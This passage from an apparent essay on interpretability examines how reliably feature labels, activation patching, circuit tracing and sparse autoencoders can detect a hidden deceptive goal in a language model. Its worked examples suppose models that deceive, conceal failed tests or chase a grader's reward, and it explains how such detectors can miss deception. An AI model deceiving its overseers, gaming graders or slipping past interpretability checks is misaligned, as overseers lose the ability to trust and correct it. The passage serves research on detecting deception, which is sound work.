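| Yes | Yes | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.250 |
| Yes | No | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.125 |
| No | Yes | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.125 |
| No | No | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.500 |

The products add up to 0.32, and dividing each one by this total gives the last column. The two rows with a deceptive model now add up to 0.375. The likelihood ratio gives the same answer:

$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.4} = \frac{0.60}{0.25} = 2.4.$$

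The odds of deception rise from 0.25 to 0.6, equivalent to a probability of 0.375. If the researcher had been certain of the label, the likelihood ratio would have been 8 and the probability would have risen to 0.667.

When the feature fires, her probability that its label is reliable falls from 0.5 to 0.375. She thought deception unlikely, so she expected the feature to fire only 24% of the time if the label was reliable, against 40% if it was unreliable. The most probable explanation, at 0.5, is now that the model is honest and the label is unreliable.

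If the feature stays inactive, that is also evidence. Inactivity has a probability of 0.4 if the model is deceptive and 0.75 if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.53 and the probability of deception falls from 0.2 to about 0.12. It would fall to about 0.05 if she were certain of the label. Her trust in the label rises to about 0.56, because she expected a reliably labeled feature to be inactive.

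A colleague who starts out 90% sure that the model is deceptive will draw the opposite conclusion about the label, and his trust in it will fall from 0.5 to about 0.31 after the same silence. He can attribute most of the surprise to the label, but he still has to lower his confidence in deception to about 83%, because the same likelihood ratio of 0.53 applies to him.

Repeating the test with the same feature usually helps. In the example, if the feature also fires on a second, independent transcript, the probability of deception rises again, to about 0.54. But Bovens and Hartmann found that a second positive result from one instrument can lower the probability of the hypothesis. This tends to happen when the instrument is probably unreliable, when an unreliable instrument would easily give positive results, and when even a reliable one would provide only a weak test. Suppose an unreliable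 feature fires with probability 0.9 whether or not the model is deceptive, and a reliable one fires with probability 0.5 on a deceptive model and 0.1 on an honest one. With the same starting beliefs, one firing raises the probability of deception to about 0.26, but a second lowers it to about 0.24, because the researcher now has good reason to suspect that the feature fires on almost everything.

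The model's weakest assumption is that a bad label behaves like a randomiser. In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau counts this among the limitations of Bovens and Hartmann's approach. A mislabelled feature generally tracks something other than what its label names. If it tracks secrecy, it may fire with probability 0.6 on deceptive models and 0.3 on honest ones, which would raise the overall ratio from 2.4 to 3.5. If it tracks careful hedging, which may be more common in honest models, the ratio could fall below 2.4. To know how much weight to give a doubtful label, a researcher needs some idea of how it is likely to be wrong.

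### A label chosen to fit the verdict

The calculation assumes that the researcher chose the label before she saw how the feature behaved in the test. Suppose instead that she reads the model's transcripts, judges five of them deceptive, searches a thousand candidate features for one that fires on all five, and labels that feature "deception". She then reports that the model's deception feature was active in every deceptive transcript.

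Even if every candidate is useless and fires on each transcript with probability 0.4, independently of the others, about ten of the thousand will pass, since $0.4^5$ is about 0.01. She is almost certain to find one whether or not the model is deceptive. The likelihood ratio of her report is therefore about 1, and the probability of deception should stay at 0.2. If she forgets how she chose the label and treats it as reliable, she will apply the ratio of 8 and raise the probability to 0.667. This reasoning is circular, because she used her verdict on the transcripts to justify the label and then used the label to support that verdict. Her procedure also discards every feature that did not fire, although if she had fixed the label in advance, the feature's failure to fire would have been evidence against deception.

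Choosing a feature by how it responds to deceptive transcripts is a reasonable way to calibrate a detector if there are independent grounds for calling the transcripts deceptive. She would have such grounds if other researchers had instructed the model to lie in those five transcripts, and the feature's firing on new transcripts could then be evidence of deception. If she only suspected that the five were deceptive, its firing on new transcripts would be much weaker evidence. The feature may track whatever made the five look suspicious, such as a flattering tone, and so also fire on flattering answers from an honest model.

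### Can probability theory assign the blame?

Holism, in this context, is the view that hypotheses face evidence only in groups. Bayesians reply that even if logic does not identify the false member of a group, probability theory can determine how much confidence each member should lose. Michael Strevens, in *The Bayesian Treatment of Auxiliary Hypotheses* (2001), isolates the effect of learning only that a hypothesis $H$ and an auxiliary $A$ are not both true:

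$$P(H \mid \text{not-}(H \wedge A)) = P(H)\,\frac{1 - P(A \mid H)}{1 - P(H \wedge A)}.$$

Suppose the hypothesis and the auxiliary assumption are independent, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. After the refutation, the probability of the hypothesis falls to about 0.78 and that of the auxiliary to about 0.13. The auxiliary falls further because it started with less support.

Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, obtained a more lopsided result from a historical case. Astronomers had observed that the Moon's motion was speeding up, and Pierre-Simon Laplace seemed to have explained this with Newton's theory. Adams later found a mistake in Laplace's mathematics, which meant that the observation conflicted with the theory. Astronomers kept Newton's theory and blamed the auxiliary assumption that tidal friction and similar influences on the Earth's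 rotation were too small to matter.

Dorling gave the theory a prior probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary 0.6. He also estimated that only about 2% of the rivals to Newton, weighted by how plausible scientists found them, would have predicted such an effect without giving up the auxiliary. The odds on the theory are then multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.02 \times \frac{0.6}{0.4}} \approx 0.97,$$

and its probability falls only from 0.9 to 0.897. The auxiliary collapses from 0.6 to 0.003.

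Dorling found that prior confidence matters less here than one would expect. If the theory starts with a probability of 0.6 and the auxiliary with 0.9, the theory still falls only to 0.56, while the auxiliary falls to 0.067. The theory's probability falls so little because its rivals could not explain the observation either. Dorling contrasts this with Marx's failed prediction that workers' living standards would decline, which was far more damaging because rival theories easily accounted for the improvement.

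The hypothesis of hidden deception is closer to the position of Marx's theory than to that of Newton's, because its obvious rival, that the model is honest, predicts a silent feature very well. In the worked example, a silent feature multiplies the odds on deception by 0.53, while the corresponding factor for Newton's theory in Dorling's analysis is 0.97. A researcher who is convinced of the deception therefore cannot use the astronomers' example to justify blaming the label and carrying on as before.

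Mayo (1997), in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics*, denies that such calculations solve the problem. She compares them to homework in which the student knows the verdict and has to find probabilities that justify it. If the numbers for the theory and the auxiliary are swapped, the same theorem implies that the theory is at fault. She also questions a prior of 0.9 for Newton, which leaves only 0.1 for all the alternatives together, including those nobody has thought of. Dorling can answer that his result holds under large changes in the priors, but it still depends on the 2%, which is his own estimate of what nineteenth-century scientists believed. Some Bayesians share these reservations. Hartmann (2024) considers Bayesianism a progressive programme in the methodology of science, but much less so in reconstructing the history of science.

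According to Mayo, scientists accept blaming an auxiliary only when there is positive evidence that it is false, from a test that does not rely on belief in the main hypothesis. Astronomers had such evidence once they saw Neptune through a telescope, but they never found Vulcan. Researchers can test a label in the same way by trying it on transcripts where they already know whether the model lied. Bayesians can accept this advice, since Bovens and Hartmann also treat calibration against a more reliable instrument as a way to strengthen evidence. In the worked example, a calibration that raised trust in the label from 0.5 to 0.9 would raise the likelihood ratio of firing from 2.4 to about 5.8, and one that lowered trust to 0.2 would reduce it to about 1.4.

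Researchers have no comparable way to check the prior probability of 0.2 for hidden deception, so Mayo's objection holds for the prior. Its effect is limited, however, because the likelihood ratio does not depend on the prior. Two researchers who disagree about whether a model is deceptive can still agree on how much a result should change their views, provided they agree on how reliable the label is and how often the feature would fire in each case.

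## Intervention experiments and the uniqueness of circuit descriptions

A researcher who doubts her labels can return to the activations they describe. Two laboratories that run the same model on the same text will get the same activations, apart from rounding, however they interpret the model. She can also change an activation and observe the effect on the output. Šekrst and Geld (2026) write in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that interpretability researchers have checked their explanations this way for most of the field's short history. The check is appealing because its result doesn't depend on the explanation, so an effect that the explanation predicts can fail to appear.

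Predictions based on a circuit description do sometimes fail. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. They found some features that computed the last digit of the sum and others that estimated its size. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as though it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit and left the tens digit unchanged. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, since 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91.

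Researchers can also find something they did not expect. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report that they expected Haiku to improvise the second line of a rhyming couplet and select a rhyme only at the end. Instead, they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break before that line. Suppressing these features there and boosting one for "green" changed the probabilities for the final word, while the same intervention at other positions had no effect.

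An intervention can produce results that contradict the researcher's expectations, but it is still not neutral. She chooses which layer and position to change, which inputs to use, how to divide the activation into parts (its basis), and what to replace the removed part with.

### How activation patching works

Activation patching, the basic experiment, copies an activation from one run of a model into another. For example, the two runs could use prompts from Lindsey and colleagues' work, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas.

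1. Run the model on the Oakland prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Dallas prompt as far as one chosen layer.
3. At one chosen token, replace the activation with the saved one from the same place in the Oakland run.
4. Let the remaining layers compute as usual and record the output.

To measure the effect, let $m$ be the model's score for "Austin" minus its score for "Sacramento". The patch has moved the output from the Dallas answer towards the Oakland answer by the fraction

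$$r = \frac{m_{\text{Dallas}} - m_{\text{patched}}}{m_{\text{Dallas}} - m_{\text{Oakland}}}.$$

With invented scores of 6 for the Dallas run, −6 for the Oakland run and −3 for the patched run, $r$ is 9/12, or 0.75. Repeating the experiment at every layer and token maps where the difference between the two prompts matters.

Parts of that map are uninformative. Patching the city's token before the first layer gives $r = 1$, because it is the same as typing "Oakland" in the prompt. Patching the final token after the last layer also gives $r = 1$, because the model has already computed its answer by then. Only the results in between provide information about how the model gets from the prompt to the answer.

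The map also depends on the pair of prompts. If the researcher had compared Dallas with Houston, a representation of Texas would have been present in both runs, and patching could not have revealed it. The map depends, too, on whether the researcher tests if a part is necessary or if it is sufficient. If two parts of the network each carry enough information to produce "Austin", disabling either one changes nothing, so each looks unnecessary even though it is sufficient. A researcher who runs only one kind of test will describe this network wrongly.

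### From Dallas to Sacramento

Lindsey and colleagues wanted to know whether Haiku answers the Dallas question in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or has memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. To test this, they needed to change only the model's representation of the state. Patching a whole activation would not settle the question, because it would carry over everything that differs between the prompts, including the name of the city.

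For this, Lindsey and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. An SAE reconstructs an activation, whereas a transcoder takes the activation as input and is trained to approximate what the MLP would add to it. "Cross-layer" means a feature at one layer can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Their transcoder had 30 million features. They labelled the relevant ones by reading texts on which each was active, sorted them by hand into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital", and drew a diagram of how the groups influence one another. They fixed the labels and groups before measuring the effect of any intervention, so they could not adjust a label to suit the result.

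They then intervened on Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated the "California" features found with the Oakland prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

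This last result is good evidence for an intermediate step. Almost any damage to the network might stop it from outputting "Austin", but very few kinds would make it output "Sacramento". We wouldn't expect a model that relied only on a memorised link from Dallas to Austin to respond this way. Lindsey and colleagues think Haiku also has such a link, though, working alongside the two steps.

Another explanation is harder to rule out. The "California" features may promote "Sacramento" directly, because the two words often appear together, without any step that looks up a capital. The experiment on "say a capital" counts against this, because it suggests that the request for a capital affects the answer. Running the swap on a prompt that asks for something else, such as a state's largest city, would test this more directly.

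### What the replacement model leaves untested

The diagram describes a replacement model, in which transcoder features replace Haiku's MLP layers. Ameisen and colleagues report that their largest transcoder for Haiku left an error of 21.7% in the MLP outputs, with an average of 235 features active per token. For a smaller, 18-layer model, the best replacement model chose the same next token as the original in half of the test cases, which excluded the easiest tokens.

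To study a single prompt, researchers add constant "error" terms for whatever the features miss and hold the model's attention patterns fixed. The resulting model matches the original model's output on that prompt exactly, but the error terms guarantee this however poorly the features describe the computation. The match is therefore equally likely whether the circuit diagram is right or wrong, so testing the diagram requires changing the network.

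Even then, some predictions are almost certain to succeed. Suppose the diagram shows feature A exciting feature B, which excites feature C, which promotes a word. When a researcher suppresses A, the fall in B comes "for free", as Ameisen and colleagues put it, because the experiment uses the same fixed weights from which they calculated the link. The effects on C and on the word are a real test. "Sacramento" meets this standard because Haiku itself produced it. Šekrst and Geld similarly argue that the check retains some independence because the answer comes from the original model, even though the features belong to the transcoder. They compare the replacement to a model organism in biology, from which researchers draw conclusions about another species based on a similarity they seldom test.

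Ameisen and colleagues tested how closely their replacement model matches the original by making the same change in both and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. On 20 prompts, they also compared one feature's influence on another according to the diagram with the effect of removing the first feature, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They conclude that their descriptions may be accurate at a very coarse level.

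Their interventions are also stronger than anything in ordinary use. They often had to set a feature to a negative multiple of its normal value to change an answer, and they typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the greatest effect. A search over layers is unlikely to produce "Sacramento" by accident, so this matters little for the swap, but it matters more for any claim about how much a feature contributes.

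Holding attention fixed also leaves part of the computation unexplained. When Haiku is asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, it chooses B. The diagram traces this choice to a feature active on text that follows "(B)", but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. Lindsey and colleagues say the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. They would consider it very modest evidence of safety if such a method found no sign of a hidden goal.

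### How attention heads got their names

The best-known circuit in a language model is described in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They attributed this behavior to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the units that copy information between positions, and named groups of these heads after their proposed roles. In their account, "duplicate token heads" detect that John appears twice, "S-inhibition heads" turn attention away from the repeated name, and "name mover heads" attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

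Wang and colleagues had experimental evidence for the label "name mover". The heads attend to the name that the model is about to produce, and their output promotes whichever name they attend to. But every sentence in the study called for a name, so these experiments could not distinguish a head that moves names from one that moves any word the question singles out. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) later studied a larger GPT-2 model on a different task, in which the model must give the colour of one object from a list. About 78% of the heads in the two circuits were the same, and heads that had copied names now copied colours, which suggests that Wang and colleagues had identified the heads' causal role correctly but labelled it too narrowly.

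When Wang and colleagues disabled the name movers, other heads, which they called "backup name movers", took over much of the work. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation when they removed layers from a larger model during factual recall. A small effect from removing a part is therefore weak evidence that the model was not using it.

The result of an experiment also depends on how researchers remove a part. Suppose a head adds the same amount to the score of every name in every test sentence, and without it the model would output "the" instead of a name. If a researcher replaces the head's output with zero, the model fails and the head looks essential, but if she replaces it with its average over the test sentences, nothing changes and the head looks irrelevant. Both results are correct. The first shows that the model needs the head's output, and the second shows that this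 output doesn't need to vary between sentences.

Wang and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with averages taken over similar sentences with three unrelated names, and the model kept 87% of its normal margin in favour of the right name. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) re-examined this circuit and others and found that such scores are sensitive to details of the procedure, including the replacement value and whether researchers cut whole heads or single connections. The 87% therefore depends on both the circuit and the method used to switch off the rest of the network.

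Agreement with an earlier circuit is a poor substitute for this kind of test. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) defines a circuit as faithful if removing every connection outside it leaves the model's performance on the task unchanged. It compares two fast methods of finding circuits. Both selected largely the same parts as earlier, slower experiments, but one method's circuits were less faithful than the other's. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* tests whether six published circuits preserve the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to them, and whether they contain anything unnecessary. Circuits that researchers had written into a model by hand came close to the ideal, while those found in trained transformers met the criteria to varying degrees.

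### How many descriptions fit one network

Even when a circuit passes such tests, other circuits may pass them equally well. Nobody can list all the alternatives in a large model, so Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". They wanted to find out which of these the network uses, and where.

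They first ran every possible circuit on its own, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. Then they looked for logical operations that fitted each neuron's activations and found 45,543 complete interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit.

The same neuron activations can support two interpretations, depending on the threshold a researcher chooses for counting the neuron as "on". Suppose a neuron has two binary inputs, and its activation is 0 when neither input is 1, 0.5 when one is, and 1 when both are. With a threshold of 0.25, the neuron computes "or". With a threshold of 0.75, it computes "and".

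Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from a proposed algorithm and searching the network for it. The standard test is an intervention in which the researcher sets one of the algorithm's intermediate values to what it would be for a different input, makes the corresponding change in the network, and checks whether the two give the same output. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 ways of matching them to the network that passed every test, including some for each algorithm. They also could not single out one explanation by preferring the simplest or the sparsest.

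Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for proposed algorithms from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of interpretations, though the reduction was no longer significant beyond four operations.

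These are toy networks, and a language model uses its neurons for far more than computing XOR. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. In one larger example, a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. The effect of adding tasks gives some hope, since it suggests that a wider range of behaviour rules out more descriptions. It also suggests that researchers should be most careful with circuits they have studied on only one narrow type of prompt.

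In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly general assumptions, any algorithm can be matched to any network if the map between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations can take any form. Researchers usually restrict the map by assuming that each variable corresponds to a direction, or a few directions, in the activations. With a flexible enough map, even language models with random weights passed the intervention test perfectly on the indirect object task, which they could not perform.

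If an activation still contains all the information in the input, an unrestricted map can recover the input, calculate whatever the algorithm requires, and produce a new activation that leads to the desired output, with the network contributing very little. An intervention test is therefore informative only if the researcher first limits what counts as a match, usually by assuming the linear representation hypothesis.

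### When the network never uses the direction

Limiting the search to directions still leaves some difficulties, as a small example shows. A network receives an input $x$, which is 1 or −1, and has three hidden units with values $h = (x, 0, x)$. Its output is $y = 2h_2 + h_3$, so $y$ always equals $x$. The first unit has no effect on the output, the second is always zero, and the third passes the input to the output.

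A researcher now patches only along the direction $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, copying that component from a run with $x = -1$ into a run with $x = 1$:

$$(1, 0, 1) + \big[(-2, 0, -2) \cdot v\big]\,v = (0, -1, 1), \qquad y = 2(-1) + 1 = -1.$$

The output flips, just as it would if the network stored $x$ along $v$ and read it from there, but the third unit still holds the old value. The patch took a difference in the first unit, which doesn't affect the output, and moved part of it into the second unit, which is inactive on every normal input.

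Makelov and colleagues (2023) argued that patching in real models can activate "dormant" pathways like this one and so misrepresent the mechanism. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues (2024) replied in part that the directions they find still let researchers predict and control the model's behaviour. Méloux and colleagues think the disagreement disappears once each side says what an explanation is for. That seems right for someone who only wants to steer a model. But a goal hypothesis is about what the network does without intervention, so Makelov and colleagues' objection still applies to it. A researcher can often address the objection by checking whether the part of the direction that affects the output also varies on ordinary inputs. In the example it does not vary, so she should discard $v$.

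### From a cause to its name

In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), the philosopher Ian Hacking gave the best-known argument for trusting interventions. He described physicists searching for fractional electric charges on a small niobium ball. They sprayed the ball with positrons to raise its charge and with electrons to lower it. Hacking concluded that if you can spray them, they are real. Experimenters who use electrons as tools to investigate something else have excellent reason to believe in them, even though nobody can see an electron.

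In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that researchers should study AI systems much as biologists study organisms, by dividing them into parts, locating functions and manipulating them systematically. Hacking's argument supports this programme and applies fairly well to the "Texas" features, which Lindsey and colleagues used to produce a new and specific result. However, researchers can also manipulate the direction $v$ with perfect reliability, even though the network never uses it. Physicists are confident in electrons because many instruments exploit the same few properties, and there is much less evidence for a feature that has changed one answer on one prompt.

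Hacking also separated belief in an entity from belief in any theory about it. Physicists who disagree about what an electron is can still build the same device for spraying electrons. By analogy, a successful intervention supports the claim that something at this place affects the output, but leaves open what to call it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Position*. If changing an activation makes a model refuse requests, they write, the experiment shows that intervening there changes refusal under the conditions tested. It does not show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will extend to new attempts to bypass the model's safeguards.

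Interventions can still support or undermine a name, provided that different names predict different results. The name "Texas" is easy to test because anyone can look up what it implies. If the features stand for a state, replacing them with another state's features should make the model answer with that state's capital, and it does. The name is still approximate, because one of the features in the group is specifically active on text about law and government in Texas. That made no difference to the question about Dallas but might to another question.

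Researchers can mislabel features even when they can check every case. In their study of addition, Ameisen and colleagues could plot a feature's activity over all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. They found numerous mistakes in the labels they had based on examples of ordinary text. For instance, they thought one feature represented a sum ending in 5, but it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. They ask how much worse the errors must be for features connected with refusal, where no such plot exists.

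Suppose that suppressing a feature labelled "grader" makes a coding model stop handling edge cases. This shows that the feature is a cause of that behaviour, but the result would be just as likely if the feature represented "standards that a piece of work has to meet". Steering a model with a feature that might mean either "deception" or "secrecy" raises the same problem.

Joshi and colleagues use the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. A magnet will reveal the difference, but looking at them, weighing them or picking them up will not. Similarly, a task can distinguish the two labels if the grader rewards something that no reasonable standard would require, such as a particular phrase in every comment, while the user asks for something the grader ignores. If suppressing the feature removes the phrase but the model still does what the user asked, "grader" is the better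 name. If the model also stops doing what the user asked, "standards" is the better name.

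## Repeated training with different seeds and dictionary sizes

A researcher can suppress a "grader" feature only if her SAE has learned one, which depends partly on how she trained it. The invented example below shows why.

Suppose a network processes pictures of coloured shapes. Each activation is the sum of one of three colour directions (red, green or blue) and one of three shape directions (square, circle or triangle). All six directions have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another, so the activation for a red square is

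$$x = c_{\text{red}} + s_{\text{square}}, \qquad \|x\| = \sqrt{2}.$$

A dictionary with one direction for each colour and each shape rebuilds all nine possible activations exactly. Each input activates two of its six directions, each with strength 1, so the sparsity penalty is $2\lambda$. A dictionary with one direction for each combination, such as $(c_{\text{red}} + s_{\text{square}})/\sqrt{2}$, also rebuilds them exactly. Each input activates only one of its nine directions, with strength $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty is about $1.41\lambda$. If we ignore the SAE's learned offset, no exact dictionary can have a lower penalty, because the lengths of vectors that sum to an activation must total at least the activation's length.

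A researcher who trains an SAE with this penalty (known as L1) and nine directions therefore has reason to expect "red square", "red circle" and "red triangle", but no "red". Six directions are too few for every combination, so "red" is much more likely to appear. If she instead uses a TopK SAE with nine directions and keeps the two largest strengths, the dictionary with "red" and the one without it both have zero training loss, and she could get either one depending on the seed.

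The network and the information in its activations are the same for every dictionary. Subtracting the "blue square" direction from the "red square" direction gives the difference between blue and red, up to a constant factor. But only some of the dictionaries have a "red" feature. If we replace the colours with "someone will score this" and the shapes with kinds of task, a researcher might find features for "scored Python exercise" and "scored essay" but none for "grader".

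### Splitting and absorption

In real SAEs, a feature from a small dictionary often splits into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, which researchers call feature splitting. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a feature active on both senses of "bank" may split usefully into "investment bank" and "river bank", or less usefully into features that detect the word in any context. Splitting has no natural end. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) point out in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* that a large enough dictionary could have a separate direction for every item in the data.

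Braun and colleagues also trained SAEs to preserve the network's final output instead of its activations. A standard SAE had to activate more than twice as many features per token to preserve the output equally well, and its feature directions were closer together. Some of the fine distinctions in a standard dictionary may therefore help reconstruct activations but have little effect on the network's output.

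Feature absorption is harder to notice. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes an example from Chanin and colleagues (2024), in which a dictionary contains a general feature, "starts with L", and a specific one for the word "lion". The general feature should be active on "lion", but it may not be.

As with the red square, if the activation for "lion" is the sum of a "starts with L" direction and a direction for the rest of the word's meaning, the penalty is 2 for activating both and 1.41 for activating one combined direction. The SAE can therefore lower its penalty by building part of "starts with L" into the "lion" direction, while still using the general feature for other words. A researcher who reads the texts that most activate the general feature will see only words beginning with L, so her label will look right. Barez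 and colleagues explain that she can find the words the feature misses by training a probe to detect the first letter, then looking for words on which the probe responds, the feature doesn't, and another active feature points partly in the probe's direction.

Absorption weakens the evidence we get when a feature doesn't fire, even if its label is correct. Suppose a "deception" feature fires on 80% of deceptive transcripts and 10% of honest ones. The likelihood ratio when it doesn't fire is then 0.2/0.9, or 0.22, which is fairly good evidence of honesty. But if a separate feature for concealing failed tests has absorbed the general one, the "deception" feature might fire on only 30% of the transcripts in which a model conceals failed tests. The ratio for that kind of deception would be 0.7/0.9, or 0.78, which is nearly worthless as evidence of honesty.

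### Is any dictionary size the right one?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) report that a larger dictionary may add features that a smaller one missed, but that splitting does not necessarily produce basic units. They compared SAEs of different sizes by a method they call stitching, which sorts the larger SAE's features into those that resemble features in the smaller one and those that are new. Any new features show that the smaller dictionary was incomplete. They also trained a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the directions in the first one's dictionary, and found that it broke them down into further interpretable parts. In the example of the coloured shapes, a meta-SAE could split "red square" back into "red" and "square".

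Leask and colleagues conclude that training ever larger SAEs is unlikely to produce one set of units that suits every task, and they are unsure whether such a set exists. They call the choice of dictionary size subjective and advise trying several sizes to see which suits the task best.

This advice is sound when the researcher can measure success independently, for example by how well a dictionary helps her remove a known error from a model. When she is looking for a particular goal in the network, following the advice carries the same risk as dividing the network in several ways and keeping the division that shows the goal best.

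### Two training runs on the same data

A feature that appears with some seeds and not others is a doubtful candidate for a part of the network, because researchers have no reason to prefer one seed to another, as they can for dictionary sizes.

Paulo and Belrose measured how much the seed matters. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model for research, using the same data in the same order. The two dictionaries list their features in arbitrary orders, so a direct comparison of the first feature in each would be meaningless. Instead, they compared them as follows:

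1. Compute the cosine similarity between every feature in one dictionary and every feature in the other.
2. Use the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity.
3. Do this separately for the encoder patterns, which determine when a feature is active, and the decoder directions, which it adds to the rebuilt activation.
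4. Count a feature as shared if it has the same partner in both pairings and a similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, two SAEs with about 131,000 features each shared only 30%. Across nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of the features in an average dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The curve that best fitted this share levelled off above zero as seeds were added, which suggests that some features would remain unmatched however many SAEs were trained.

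Two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.04, so a match at the threshold of 0.7 is not due to chance. But the threshold allows an angle of about 45 degrees between matched directions. "Red" and "red square" have a similarity of 0.71, so their directions would narrowly pass as the same feature. The percentages could therefore overstate the true agreement about concepts.

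Some of the unshared features are meaningful. Paulo and Belrose had a language model label the features and scored each label by how well it identified the texts on which its feature was active. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 out of 1. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and was labeled as responding to fragments of words. Paulo and Belrose chose this pair as an illustration, and features that recurred in more dictionaries had better scores on average. A good score also doesn't show that another SAE would have found the same direction, because it measures only how well the label fits.

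They also found that SAEs trained with the L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs did, and that agreement was lower in larger dictionaries. They cite earlier studies of GPT-2 that reported over 90% agreement, but these used smaller dictionaries and the L1 penalty. Braun and colleagues likewise found that standard L1 SAEs learn similar features from different seeds, but the features of SAEs they trained only to preserve the network's output differed considerably between seeds. Apparently many different sets of features lead to the same output, so training an SAE to preserve that output does not single out the features the network uses.

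### What recurs in 96 runs

Gerasimov and colleagues examined which individual features depend on the seed and whether those features have anything in common. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, changing only the starting values. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to it. A feature with a match in 57 of them has an estimated chance of reappearing of 57/95, or 0.6.

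The average chance was about 0.75, so we would expect two of these SAEs to share about 75% of their features. This is much higher than the 42% and 30% that Paulo and Belrose found, but the studies don't contradict each other. They used different models, layers and dictionary sizes, and Gerasimov and colleagues required only the decoder directions to match. Both groups found that requiring one-to-one matches made little difference, so that requirement explains little of the gap.

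Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. The proportions of stable and unstable features depend on how the SAE enforces sparsity. The table compares three types of SAE at similar levels of sparsity. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

| SAE type | Average active features | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
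|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

More training helps only up to a point. Even after 10 billion tokens, about 8% of the TopK features were unstable.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much the unstable features matter by removing groups of features from the reconstructed activations. To make the comparison fair, they removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are active on 0.18% of tokens and stable ones on 0.44%. Removing the unstable features hardly affected the reconstruction, and it only slightly worsened GPT-2's predictions when they put the altered activations back into the model. Removing the much smaller group of stable features did much more damage.

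Unstable features also more often had labels about spelling, capital letters and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their labels, compared with 11% for stable features. Labels of stable features more often described phrases, grammatical roles or broad groups of meanings. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from the label alone with 88% accuracy.

These results are reassuring if the aim is to describe what a model does on ordinary text, but less so if the aim is to find a hidden goal. The removal experiment measures the average effect over a large body of text. A feature that is active on one token in a million, as a feature involved in deception might be, can hardly affect that average, even if it determines what the model does on that token.

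### Different axes for the same space

An unstable feature may be missing from the next dictionary because nothing in the network corresponds to it, or because the next SAE described the same part of the activations with different directions. Similarly, two surveyors could map the same flat field using different axes if it had no landmarks to guide their choice.

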